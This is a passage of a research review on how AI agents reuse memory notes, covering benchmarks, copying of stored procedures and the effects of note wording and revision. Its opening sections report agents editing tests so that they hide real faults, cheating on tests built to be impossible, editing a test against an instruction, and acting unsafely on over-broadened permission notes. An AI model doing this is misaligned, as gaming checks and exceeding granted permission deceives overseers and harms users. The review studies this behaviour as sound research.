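Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the program was broken and the test was correct. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. In 33 of 60 attempts with notes, the five Claude models changed the test so that it no longer caught this fault, compared with none of 15 attempts without memory. In 30 of the 33, the new test required the program to let an unknown role delete things, so fixing the program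 later would make the test fail.

The team also used 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5, 4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1 for Fable 5 (from 18% to 19%).

These rates count a run that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95% and Fable 5's from 22% to 34%, so Fable 5 was less resistant than its overall rate suggests. Much of Opus 4.7's overall increase came from finishing more runs, since its rate among finished runs rose only from 88% to 95%.

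Opus 4.8 made a read-time error partway through one attempt. The agent first wrote that its task concerned Django, a web framework, and not the small repository in its notes. After the grader rejected its solution, the agent decided that the task matched the pattern in its notes after all and edited a test, despite an instruction in the prompt not to modify it.

Each condition used only six series of repair sessions per model, so a few unusual notes could affect the results. On the 50 broken programs, for example, Opus 4.8 hid 41.2% of the faults with notes from ten sessions but 17.8% with notes from fifteen.

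### Notes compared with transcripts

Agents were usually safer with the full transcript than with a note about it. The difference was largest in the test-repair experiment. The table shows the percentage of the 50 faults that agents hid.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
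| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Fable 5's figures are hard to compare because its safety filter stopped 47% of sessions without memory, 39% with notes and 91% with transcripts.

Transcripts had no advantage over notes on 47 of the confirmation tasks, in which the user asked the agent to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript, and both Opus models did slightly worse with transcripts. On the other 153 tasks, which involved a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. Liang and colleagues do not know why the batch tasks differ.

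Transcripts keep the original context, so the batch results show that keeping it in memory is not enough to prevent harm. The gap between notes and transcripts on other tasks doesn't measure write-time error alone, because notes are also shorter and often worded more like instructions.

### Broad wording and actual harm

Liang and colleagues measured write-time error directly by comparing 599 permission notes with the instructions behind them. Their scale ran from level 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to level 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). They found that 93.0% of the notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

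But the ratings did not reliably predict harm. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, almost as often as notes at level 4 (86.0%). Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes contained a standing rule, meant to apply in future sessions too, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Yet these notes still raised the model's rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons.

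One result suggests that a standing rule nevertheless matters. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already contained a long profile of the user's unrelated interests, fewer of its notes included such a rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. Notes with a rule still led to rates of about 80%, so notes without one must have led to much lower rates. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent reduction.

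A direct test would give agents the same note with and without its context, as in the minimal example. Liang and colleagues did not run this test. The closest evidence comes from *COUNTERMEM*, where deleting the statement of when a correction applies nearly tripled harmful use of that correction.

### The same error in problem-solving

Models also over-apply lessons about how to solve a task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. A note recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for tasks that involve changing a substance's state, although some of these tasks require cooling.

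In *GEPA-Curator* (2026), two failed web tasks led to a rule to always check the user's own groups and projects before public pages. The agent then failed a task it had previously solved in five actions by starting from a public page.

A lesson can also stop being true. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the horizontal controls reverse between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 assumed in the next level that the controls still worked the old way. Nothing in the first level could have exposed the mistake, because the belief was true there.

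For single-answer reasoning, the main evidence comes from *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,050 conversations where an earlier strategy, rule or belief does not fit the final question. One conversation asks the model to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1, after earlier puzzles that needed only basic arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash found the answer, 4! × 1 × 1 × 1, when it saw only the final question, but kept trying basic arithmetic when the earlier puzzles were included.

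On a subset where the user had moved on to a new task, the average score was 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a related history that contained no trap, and 31.1% with the trap. The score also includes format, relevance and efficiency, but correctness alone fell from 96.9% to 45.3%. The result with the harmless history rules out conversation length as the main cause. But these memories were mostly conversations, not distilled notes, and the team designed them to mislead, so the results don't measure how often ordinary lessons cause such errors.

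### Attempts to keep notes within their scope

Liang and colleagues propose two remedies but did not test them. One is to train models to record the occasion for a permission and who gave it. The other is to have the software ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Other researchers have tested related ideas, with partial success.

Wang, Luo and colleagues added a prompt that warns the model about four kinds of misleading memory. The warning raised scores on their benchmark by 11.3 to 14.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash but only 2.5 to 4.2 points for a Qwen3 model, and both models remained vulnerable to misleading memories. Because the warning names the kinds of trap in the benchmark, it probably helps more there than it would elsewhere.

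Leaving a memory out may work better than adding a comment to it. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested this on 200 tasks in which a memory from one area of the user's life could leak into another. Agents failed 42.5% of the time when every memory stayed in the prompt with a comment on how it should influence them, and 25.0% when the system removed memories with low influence scores. Two ways of labelling the same memories made no reliable difference.

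However, removal can also make agents miss useful preferences. On another benchmark, a filter that judged each part of a memory against the current question reduced the use of preferences outside their scope from 33.3% to 25.3%, but the rate at which agents failed to apply a useful preference rose from 14.7% to 20.0%.

Another option, used in *STRATA* (2026), is to link a stored procedure to a warning about the opposite goal. In the paper's ScienceWorld tests, a memory system retrieved a procedure for the opposite of the current goal. The agent followed it and scored −100 on tasks that an agent without memory solved. Automatically placed links raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7.

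Models can also over-apply a rule about which text to trust. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave skill documentation absolute priority over user memory to settle conflicts about configuration. With some models, the rule also overrode users' limits on irreversible actions such as deleting accounts.

### Why some notes dominate and others do nothing

These large effects seem to contradict the finding of Zhao, Wang and colleagues that agents often disregard distilled notes. The difference may come from the kinds of notes the two studies used. "Do not ask for confirmation" is a directive that settles a choice the agent faces in almost every task, and the agent can obey it in a single step. To follow the advice to look up exact names when search results are ambiguous, the agent has to recognise the ambiguity and fit the advice into its usual way of searching, which may succeed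 without it.

This is an interpretation, but other results are consistent with it. The AppWorld rule to always submit a concrete answer was a directive, and it strongly affected behaviour. The lessons agents wrote after chance failures also concerned a single choice, between two tools. Even in the overreliance errors that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found, agents trusted a note about what to expect on a page instead of looking at the page.

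*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the difference. Its agents had memories in which a user had mentioned a rule in passing, for example that every public endpoint (an address where outside programs send requests) needs a limit on how often anyone can call it. A later task required the rule but did not mention it. Agents applied the rule 52.6% of the time when it appeared among other retrieved memories, and 94.7% of the time when an extra model call restated it in a labelled block at the top. When the extra call produced a general summary instead, they applied the rule 40.0% of the time. The result cannot show that the rule's form alone was responsible, because the restatement also changed its position and there were only 20 scenarios.

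In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) also found that agents followed imperative rules more reliably than descriptions of past corrections. Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule did not improve compliance and sometimes slightly reduced it, perhaps because the model then judged whether to obey. But the systems they compared also differed in several other ways, including when the rules appeared.

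At least two other explanations are possible. One is that the studies measured different things. Liang and colleagues counted specific actions, and some of these, such as inventing flaws in sound arguments, were rare without memory, so even a small effect would be visible. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured task success, which can stay the same when behaviour changes. The other is that models may give more weight to a user's wishes than to their own lessons. The test-repair notes are evidence against this, because they recorded the agent's own procedure and still had large effects.

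An experiment could separate the effect of a note's wording from the effect of the kind of decision it concerns. Researchers would choose two lessons, one about a single choice, such as whether to ask before deleting a file, and one about a longer method, such as how to search for a person. They would write each lesson as a rule and as advice, keeping its length and position in the prompt the same. Agents would attempt tasks where the lesson fits and tasks where it doesn't, with a placebo for comparison. The researchers would record whether the agents took the advised action and whether they succeeded at the task.

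If rules changed behaviour much more than advice for both lessons, wording would be the main cause. If both versions had large effects on the single choice and small effects on the search, the kind of decision would matter more than the wording. If all four notes changed what agents did but rarely changed their success, much of the apparent conflict between the two studies would come from measuring different things.

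## When do models copy from notes instead of reasoning with them?

A model copies from a note when it reuses a stored answer, command or method without checking that it suits the new task. This often works. If the new task is of the same kind as the old one, a model that copies a good method will score the same as one that reasons through the task. Their scores differ only when something in the task makes the stored method wrong. Whether a higher score is evidence of better reasoning therefore depends on what the notes contain and how closely the new tasks resemble the old ones.

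### Answers, procedures and advice

Suppose a model has added the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and got 5,050. It could save any of these notes:

- An answer: "The total is 5,050."
- A procedure: "Multiply the last number by the number after it, then halve the result."
- General advice: "Pair numbers from opposite ends of the list, because every pair has the same total."

The table shows what happens on three later tasks if the model copies the answer, copies the procedure, or works out how the advice applies.

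| New task | Correct total | Copied answer | Copied procedure | Advice, worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 | 50 pairs of 101 = 5,050 |
| Add 1 to 60 | 1,830 | 5,050 | 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 | 30 pairs of 61 = 1,830 |
| Add 21 to 60 | 1,620 | 5,050 | 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 | 20 pairs of 81 = 1,620 |

The copied procedure fails on the last task because it assumes that the list starts at 1. A model can correct for this by summing the numbers from 1 to 60 as before, then subtracting the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 20 × 21 / 2 = 210, so the answer is 1,830 − 210 = 1,620.

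If the note contains the answer, a higher score shows only that the model can find it in the prompt. If the note contains a procedure, a higher score shows that the model can recognise a suitable task and carry out the steps. That is useful, but it may not require reasoning about why the steps work. General advice leaves the model to work out the steps, so a higher score is better evidence of reasoning. Even then, the model must do worse both without the advice and with a placebo, since it may already be able to use the pairing trick without help.

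### The program for the Game of 24

The best-known large gain from a reused procedure is on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o rose from 10% to 99%. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the rise to the Python program in its memory, and their other results support this explanation. GPT-4o solved only 6% when the prompt contained similar past puzzles with the model's own responses but no distilled memory. An old solution, such as 8 × (7 + 7 − 11), doesn't work for different numbers, and many of those responses were probably wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% with the same memory system, because it kept doing the arithmetic itself instead of using a program.

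GPT-4o improved about as much on a second task, filling in the missing operators in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6, but most of the gain came from the system's instructions, which cover writing and running code. Its score rose from 50% to 88% with those instructions and an empty memory, and to between 99% and 100% with stored code.

Reusing the program was sensible because it works on any puzzle of this type. A test of reasoning would change the rules, for example by making the target 30. A model that ran the old program unchanged would then still produce expressions equal to 24.

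### Similar tasks and similar outputs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied copying in three agents that store past executions rather than distilled advice. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of similar past tasks. The more closely the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which the team calls experience-following.

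For the patient-records agent, they measured similarity as follows:

1. A model converts the text of each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Input similarity is the cosine of the angle between the new task's embedding and that of the closest retrieved task. It is 1 if they point in the same direction.
3. Output similarity is the score that a plagiarism detector for code gives when it compares the agent's new program with the one in that record.

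By itself, the correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions should have similar programs, so even an agent without memory would probably show some correlation. The plotted values are also running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, so two measures that both drift upwards as the memory grows will appear related. For the driving agent, the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the predicted path and the correct one, which, taken literally, measures accuracy rather than resemblance to the stored record.

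A further experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, so its output depended on the records' contents. When the agent saved all its attempts, it fell further behind the corrected version over time, because flawed records led to flawed paths, which it saved and which then influenced later tasks. When it saved only paths close to the correct one, the gap gradually disappeared.

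The table shows how the rule for saving attempts affected each agent's success rate, in per cent.

| Attempts saved | Patient records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Those a model judged successful | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

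The strictest rule worked best for all three agents, but it needs the correct answers, which the team used in place of a human reviewer.

Some records were unhelpful even when the tasks looked alike. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to bad results raised the patient-records agent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues add that some of these records seemed correct. Checking whether an attempt succeeded is therefore not enough to show that it is worth imitating.

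Errors may spread through distilled rules in a similar way. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a cycle in which a faulty rule leads to faulty actions, the agent records them, and a model later distils the same faulty rule from the record. Deleting the original rule does not break the cycle, because the record remains. The paper proposes keeping the records but writing fresh guidance for each task and then discarding it. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 52.6% of tasks with this method, 34.0% with stored rules and 43.8% with stored records. The method also learns from past results which kind of guidance to write, so the gain may not come from breaking the cycle. The direct evidence for the cycle is an association between older and newer rules.

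### What carries over from one domain to another

Copying an old solution is harder when the notes come from a different kind of task. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Transfer Learning* with six coding benchmarks, which range from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research. For each task, GPT-5-mini received three notes drawn only from the other five benchmarks. Its average success rate rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed.

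The team then had GPT-5 review attempts at tasks that the agent had failed without notes but passed with them, and classify how the notes had helped. GPT-5 attributed only 5.5% of the gains to transferred algorithmic strategy, such as a method for solving a certain type of problem. It attributed most to general working habits, such as inspecting files before editing them, making small changes and keeping to the required output format. In one case, a note from a set of programming puzzles recommended writing quick, self-contained tests. The agent cited the note while repairing the web framework Django, and passed a task it had failed without notes.

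This breakdown is less certain than its precise figure makes it seem. The published rates correspond to a net gain of 18 tasks out of 491, and some tasks would have changed from fail to pass by chance. GPT-5 could still have found a plausible reason for each of those changes. The baseline had no notes, so part of the gain may also be a presence effect.

Algorithms also had little opportunity to transfer in this experiment. The note-writing instructions called for general insights and excluded file-specific details, and an algorithm for one benchmark may have no use in another. The 5.5% figure therefore describes what helped in this setting and doesn't show that models can't apply a borrowed algorithm where it fits.

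Copying also caused some of the failures. In one, the agent applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task. Kim and colleagues found that full records of past attempts, which contain many such details, raised the average only to 53.4%.

A memory system can also help through how it stores and retrieves experience, regardless of what that experience contains. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* varies the system and its contents separately as agents move from programming problems to mathematics. Programming memories that the agents could read but not add to were of limited benefit compared with no memory. Transferring the memory system helped or hurt depending on the system. Gains reached 15 percentage points for the weaker of two small models and 7 for the stronger, but these are the largest observed and may be partly luck.

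The two studies are compatible. Habits such as testing a change before submitting it are useful in almost any coding task, but most of these habits have no obvious equivalent in a written mathematics problem.

### Changing the numbers, then the conditions

The most direct way to detect copying is to alter the task, as in the addition example. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two new versions of each of 279 difficult mathematics problems. The simple version usually has different numbers and can be solved by the original method. The hard version has a small change that makes that method fail.

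They then put the original problem and its full solution in the prompt. As a control, they used a solved problem chosen at random from the same subject. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in per cent.

| Solved example in the prompt | Original method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Random problem from the same subject | 62.37 | 40.86 |
| The original problem | 83.15 | 49.46 |

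Compared with the random example, the original solution added 20.8 points where its method still worked and 8.6 points where it did not. The 8.6-point gain suggests that the model could use parts of a solution without following all of it. But the original solution also seems to have misled the model. On the hard versions, 57 answers changed from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong. For o1-mini, 24 answers changed in each direction, so the score stayed the same.

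Not all of these changes were due to the example, because a model's answers also vary between runs. One hard problem has ten people at a round table, three of whom will give presentations. In the original, the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The person in the middle must then present second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

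Without an example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one. A model can therefore fall back on a method it learned in training, and researchers need to test it without notes to tell this apart from copying. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and used full solutions, so newer models with distilled notes may behave differently.

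Agents face the same problem when two tasks differ by one step. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household, practise tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then "put a clean X in Y". The procedure for the earlier tasks is to take the object, go to the right place and put it down, with no cleaning step.

With full records from both kinds of task, the agent succeeded on 71.0% of the cleaning tasks, down from 80.5% with records of cleaning tasks alone. On the tasks it could not solve without memory, adding the earlier records lowered success by 26.1 points. Distilled notes from the earlier tasks instead raised success from 65.5% to 72.0%. This suggests that notes are less likely than full records to carry over an incomplete procedure, but the agent ended up succeeding about as often with either kind of memory. Counting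 how often it skipped the cleaning would show more directly whether it had copied the old steps.

### Measuring overlap and removing answers

A researcher can also compare the wording or code of a response with the note. The overlap means little by itself, because the model might have written something similar anyway. What matters is the difference:

extra overlap = (overlap when the model reads the note) − (overlap when it does not)

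If a model's program matches 70% of the code in a note when the model has read the note and 60% when it has not, only 10 percentage points of the overlap are due to the note. A large increase in overlap is evidence that the model reused the note, but the reuse may be appropriate. The strongest sign of unthinking copying is a detail that makes sense only in the task the note came from, such as a target of 24 in a puzzle that asks for 30.

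Another precaution is to remove answers from the notes before the test. *SkillsBench* bans task solutions, including file names, constants, expected outputs and exact sequences of commands, and uses an AI agent to check each submission for them. For *SkillRevise* (2026), a system that revises skills after failed attempts, researchers checked the final skills by hand and found no direct answers. They acknowledge that earlier drafts could have contained some, and that a skill can be fitted to the tests without stating any answer.

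Whether a model can copy from its notes also depends on where they come from. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested a Qwen model on the 2026 AIME with memory from earlier attempts at the same question, from other questions, or from the 2025 exam. Repeated attempts at one question can reuse earlier solutions, so they are not independent trials. Memory from the 2025 exam makes this kind of copying impossible, and the gains and losses still went in the same directions.

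Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *EngramBench* around this separation. Its learning projects and test projects require similar engineering skills, such as recovering from a crash, but share no business logic. GPT-5.5 attempted four test projects three times each. With 20 skills distilled from the learning projects, it passed 51.25% of the hidden tests, compared with 46.63% without them. Most of the gain came from one project, and the score fell slightly on another. Average coding time changed more, falling from 189 minutes to 84.

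When Tan and colleagues left only three basic skills, coding time returned to at least 191 minutes, so some skill text in the prompt was not enough to save time. They designed this comparison after seeing earlier results, and it changed both the amount of text and its content. The benchmark can rule out copied project code, but not a reused procedure, because it allows skills to include general templates and pseudocode. Testing whether the agent reasons about a template would require a project where following the template exactly gives the wrong result.

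## Which notes help, and which models benefit from them?

The effect of notes depends on how many the agent reads, how they are written, which model reads them and when it receives them. Recent studies vary these conditions, though some isolate them better than others. Almost all compare notes with no notes or with another version of the same notes. Only one measured how often agents succeeded with an irrelevant note in the prompt.

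### The number of notes

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of notes that agents read on AppWorld. In their system, a model attempts training tasks, writes one to three lessons after each attempt, and merges lessons that give the same advice into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons, which became 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson. The table shows the percentage of 168 new tasks that each of two models completed.

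| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 89.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 39.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 29 | 55.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 51.2 |

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a weak model needs less. The results in the first half of the table are fairly solid, because DeepSeek-V3.2's full rise is 16 tasks and the team treats differences of under five tasks (about three points) as noise. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of DeepSeek, but its total barely changed.

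The evidence for giving weak models fewer guidelines is weaker. gpt-oss-120b solved seven more tasks with 29 guidelines than with 199. The team found the better setting by trying four settings on the test tasks, which favours any that scored well by chance. Even with all 199 guidelines, gpt-oss-120b gained 11.3 points over no notes, more than DeepSeek's 9.5.

The sets differed in content as well as size. DeepSeek's 47 guidelines were the ones that several attempts had produced independently, and the other 144 were one-off lessons about particular situations. The set of 12 came from a separate prompt that asked for a short list of rules. DeepSeek may therefore have improved because the one-off lessons were useful, rather than because the set was larger. Adding 144 irrelevant guidelines to the 47 would test this, but the study has no placebo.

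A lesson that many attempts produce can still be wrong. One popular guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without notes. The team fixed this by rewriting the guideline so that the agent sets the limit explicitly and continues until a page comes back empty.

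A large set of guidelines also helped GLM-5.3-Flash in CUGA, IBM's own agent. Averaged over two runs, the model completed 87.8% of the tasks without notes, 88.4% with 29 guidelines and 93.2% with all 164. But GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its 72 guidelines, and Gemma-4-31B gained only 1.2 points from its 87 guidelines. Each model wrote its own guidelines, so the differences between models could reflect how well they write notes as much as how well they use them.

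### Skills that suit strong models better

A researcher can compare models fairly by giving them all the same text. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models and 607 tasks from three benchmarks, each task with a skill written by people. Averaged over all the tasks, the skills helped every model slightly, with no clear difference in gain between strong and weak models.

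The team then selected 103 pairs of task and skill. In each pair, the skill had to raise the average score of the two strongest models by at least 10 points, and by at least 10 points more than it raised the average of the three weakest. If the strongest models already had almost perfect scores, the team used two mid-range models instead. On these pairs, GPT-5.6-luna gained 31.1 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8.

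The selection rule guarantees a gap of this kind. Each model attempted each task only once with the skill and once without, so some pairs would qualify by luck. Suppose the two strongest models each solve a task half the time, with or without the skill, and the weak models never solve it. For each strong model, the chance of failing without the skill and passing with it is 1/4, and the chance of no change is 1/2. The pair qualifies if both models improve (1/16), or if one improves and the other doesn't change (2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4). A useless skill would qualify 5/16 of the time, or about 31%.

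A later rerun suggests that luck affected the result. Gemma-4-E4B averaged 2.9% on the 103 pairs with the original skills and 10.4% when the team reran it with the same skills. The 7.5-point rise would cancel most of its reported loss. If strong and weak models gained about equally over all 607 tasks, the weak ones probably gained more on the 504 that the team left out. The selected pairs are useful for studying how weak models fail, but they aren't evidence that weak models benefit less from skills in general.

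In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these pairs, the agent broke a requirement already stated in the skill. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a guide to rewriting skills for weak models. It recommends stating the task first, saying which tools exist, giving each requirement a clear end point and finishing with a check. When Kimi-K3, a strong model, rewrote the skills using this guide, the three weak models' scores rose by 5.1 to 14.1 points. Gemma gained the most, but its gain falls to 6.6 points if the later rerun is used as the baseline.

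One spreadsheet task shows what the guide can add. The agent had to fill in formulas and recalculate the file. Using a skill that Kimi-K3 had rewritten without the guide, the agent wrote all 160 formulas, found that the command "python" did not exist, and stopped. The version written with the guide listed "python3" as an alternative and required the agent to check the saved file against the raw data. Using this version, the agent recovered from the same error, found a lookup range off by two columns, and passed every test.

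The guide was tested against a better control than most remedies. Kimi-K3 also rewrote the skills with just a one-sentence instruction to make them work for all models, and the skills it rewrote with the full guide scored 5.1 to 6.0 points higher. In another experiment, seven models revised their own skills over five rounds after seeing their failures, and all seven finished higher with the guide than without it. If the guide had no effect, all seven would finish higher by chance once in 128 times. But the team had developed the guide from failures on the same 103 pairs and did not test a placebo skill.

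### Short accounts of earlier repairs

In a study of coding agents by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), *REM*, notes hurt the strongest models most. The researchers gave agents a document of about 270 tokens on an earlier bug fix that seemed related to the new task. The document described how to locate the fault, understand it, fix it and verify the repair. If the agent then failed a test, the system briefly showed it a longer record of the earlier edits.

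Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 99 tasks three times. It fixed 27.6% of the bugs with the full system, 26.9% with only the short document and 24.9% without memory. The full system did better than no memory in all three rounds, but the total difference is only eight successes out of 297 attempts (p = 0.22). The cost per task fell by 17%.

This study tested an irrelevant note, a summary of an unrelated repair. With it, the agent fixed 23 bugs, the same number as without memory in that round. The result gives no sign that merely having a note in the prompt affects performance, but it comes from a single run. The irrelevant note was also an ordinary summary, whereas the notes that seemed to help were four-part documents. A four-part document about an unrelated repair would be a closer control.

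Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the text the agents used. They listed the file paths and code names in each text and counted how many the agent later wrote in its reasoning or commands, leaving out any that also appeared in the matching run without memory.

| Text given to the agent | Approximate tokens | Names the agent used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an unrelated repair | 380 | 3.4 |
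| Full record of the related repair | 111,000 | 27.2 |
| Summary of the related repair | 390 | 45.7 |
| Four-part document on the related repair | 540 | 64.7 |
| REM's four-part document | 270 | 69.1 |

Agents used a much larger share of the names in REM's four-part documents than in summaries or full records. They may not have followed the advice, since an agent can open a file because a note names it and learn nothing from the rest. Successful agents had used a slightly larger share of the names than unsuccessful ones when given summaries or full records, but not when given REM's documents.

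The same kind of document helped three models and hurt two. The three that fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs without memory gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from it. The two that fixed more than 47% without memory did worse in every memory condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Choosing the correct earlier repair for these two models did not remove the loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document interrupts a strong model that would have found the bug by itself.

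Each model had only one run per condition, so the pattern needs to be replicated. It also conflicts with the AppWorld results, where GPT-5.5 completed 92.3% of the tasks without notes and 95.2% with 207 guidelines. One possible reason is that AppWorld's guidelines describe quirks of its apps that even a strong model can't know beforehand, whereas a strong model can often find a bug without reading about another one. A model's strength is therefore a poor predictor of whether it needs notes unless we also know what the notes contain.

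### Rewriting the same notes many times

Many systems keep revising their notes as new experience arrives. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tests this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of the puzzles without memory. It then received their correct solutions one at a time and updated its notes after each. After ten passes, it solved 10 of the 19. When it wrote notes from all the solutions at once, it solved 18.

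The fall from 19 to 10 overstates the damage, because the team had chosen puzzles that the model happened to solve. In ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 70.0% with notes written in one go and 55.8% with notes updated one puzzle at a time. A fairer comparison used a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time. The model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. With the notes from ten passes, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

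The team then changed the update procedure one part at a time and tested the model on new puzzles of the same types.

| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add or delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no notes | 76.6 |

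Without memory, the model scored 38.6%. Rewriting therefore removed most of the benefit, and the model did best when it kept the original solutions. The three middle figures seem to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so the small gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Hiding the old notes also did not help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time.

When the model could choose what to keep, it stored mostly raw puzzles and solutions and wrote few lessons. The stored puzzles alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while the lessons alone never beat having no memory. This setting favours raw records like these, since the new puzzles were of the same types as the stored ones and a correct program is easy to adapt. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory, 75.3% with ACE's notes and 91.1% with the records the notes were written from.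 In AppWorld, neither notes nor records were consistently better, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's notes (74%) than with any set of records (at most 70%).

Capable models can still get worse as they update their own notes. Four models were free to inspect, edit and delete their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory and peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 updates. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Each score covers 50 puzzles, and measuring from the peak exaggerates the later fall. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting score, at 48% compared with 40%.

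The researchers tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by padding the prompt with unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with about 99,000 tokens of padding and 24.6% with about 791,000, so the extra length made little difference. But they did not test a prompt without padding. If the test puzzles were the same as in the main experiment, where the model scored 38.6% without memory, then the first 99,000 tokens of padding lowered its score by about ten points, which would be a harmful presence effect.

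An automatic search for better prompts raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to rely less on its notes by studying the examples first and treating any strategy in the notes as a tentative hint. The team compared this prompt with the old prompt using the same notes, but not with a placebo.

### Lessons written once

Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) found in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* that distilled lessons can work better than records. Their model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, wrote one lesson for each past problem and never revised it. For each new problem, a search retrieved the lessons from the most similar past problems. Lessons and records both worked better than no context. Lessons did better than records on WebShop and on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, but slightly worse in mathematics.

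Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of record. An agent's record is full of web pages and command output, which a lesson leaves out, whereas a mathematical solution is mostly reasoning that the model can use directly. The comparison also gave lessons an advantage, because the model wrote each lesson after seeing several attempts and their scores, while the record was a single successful attempt.

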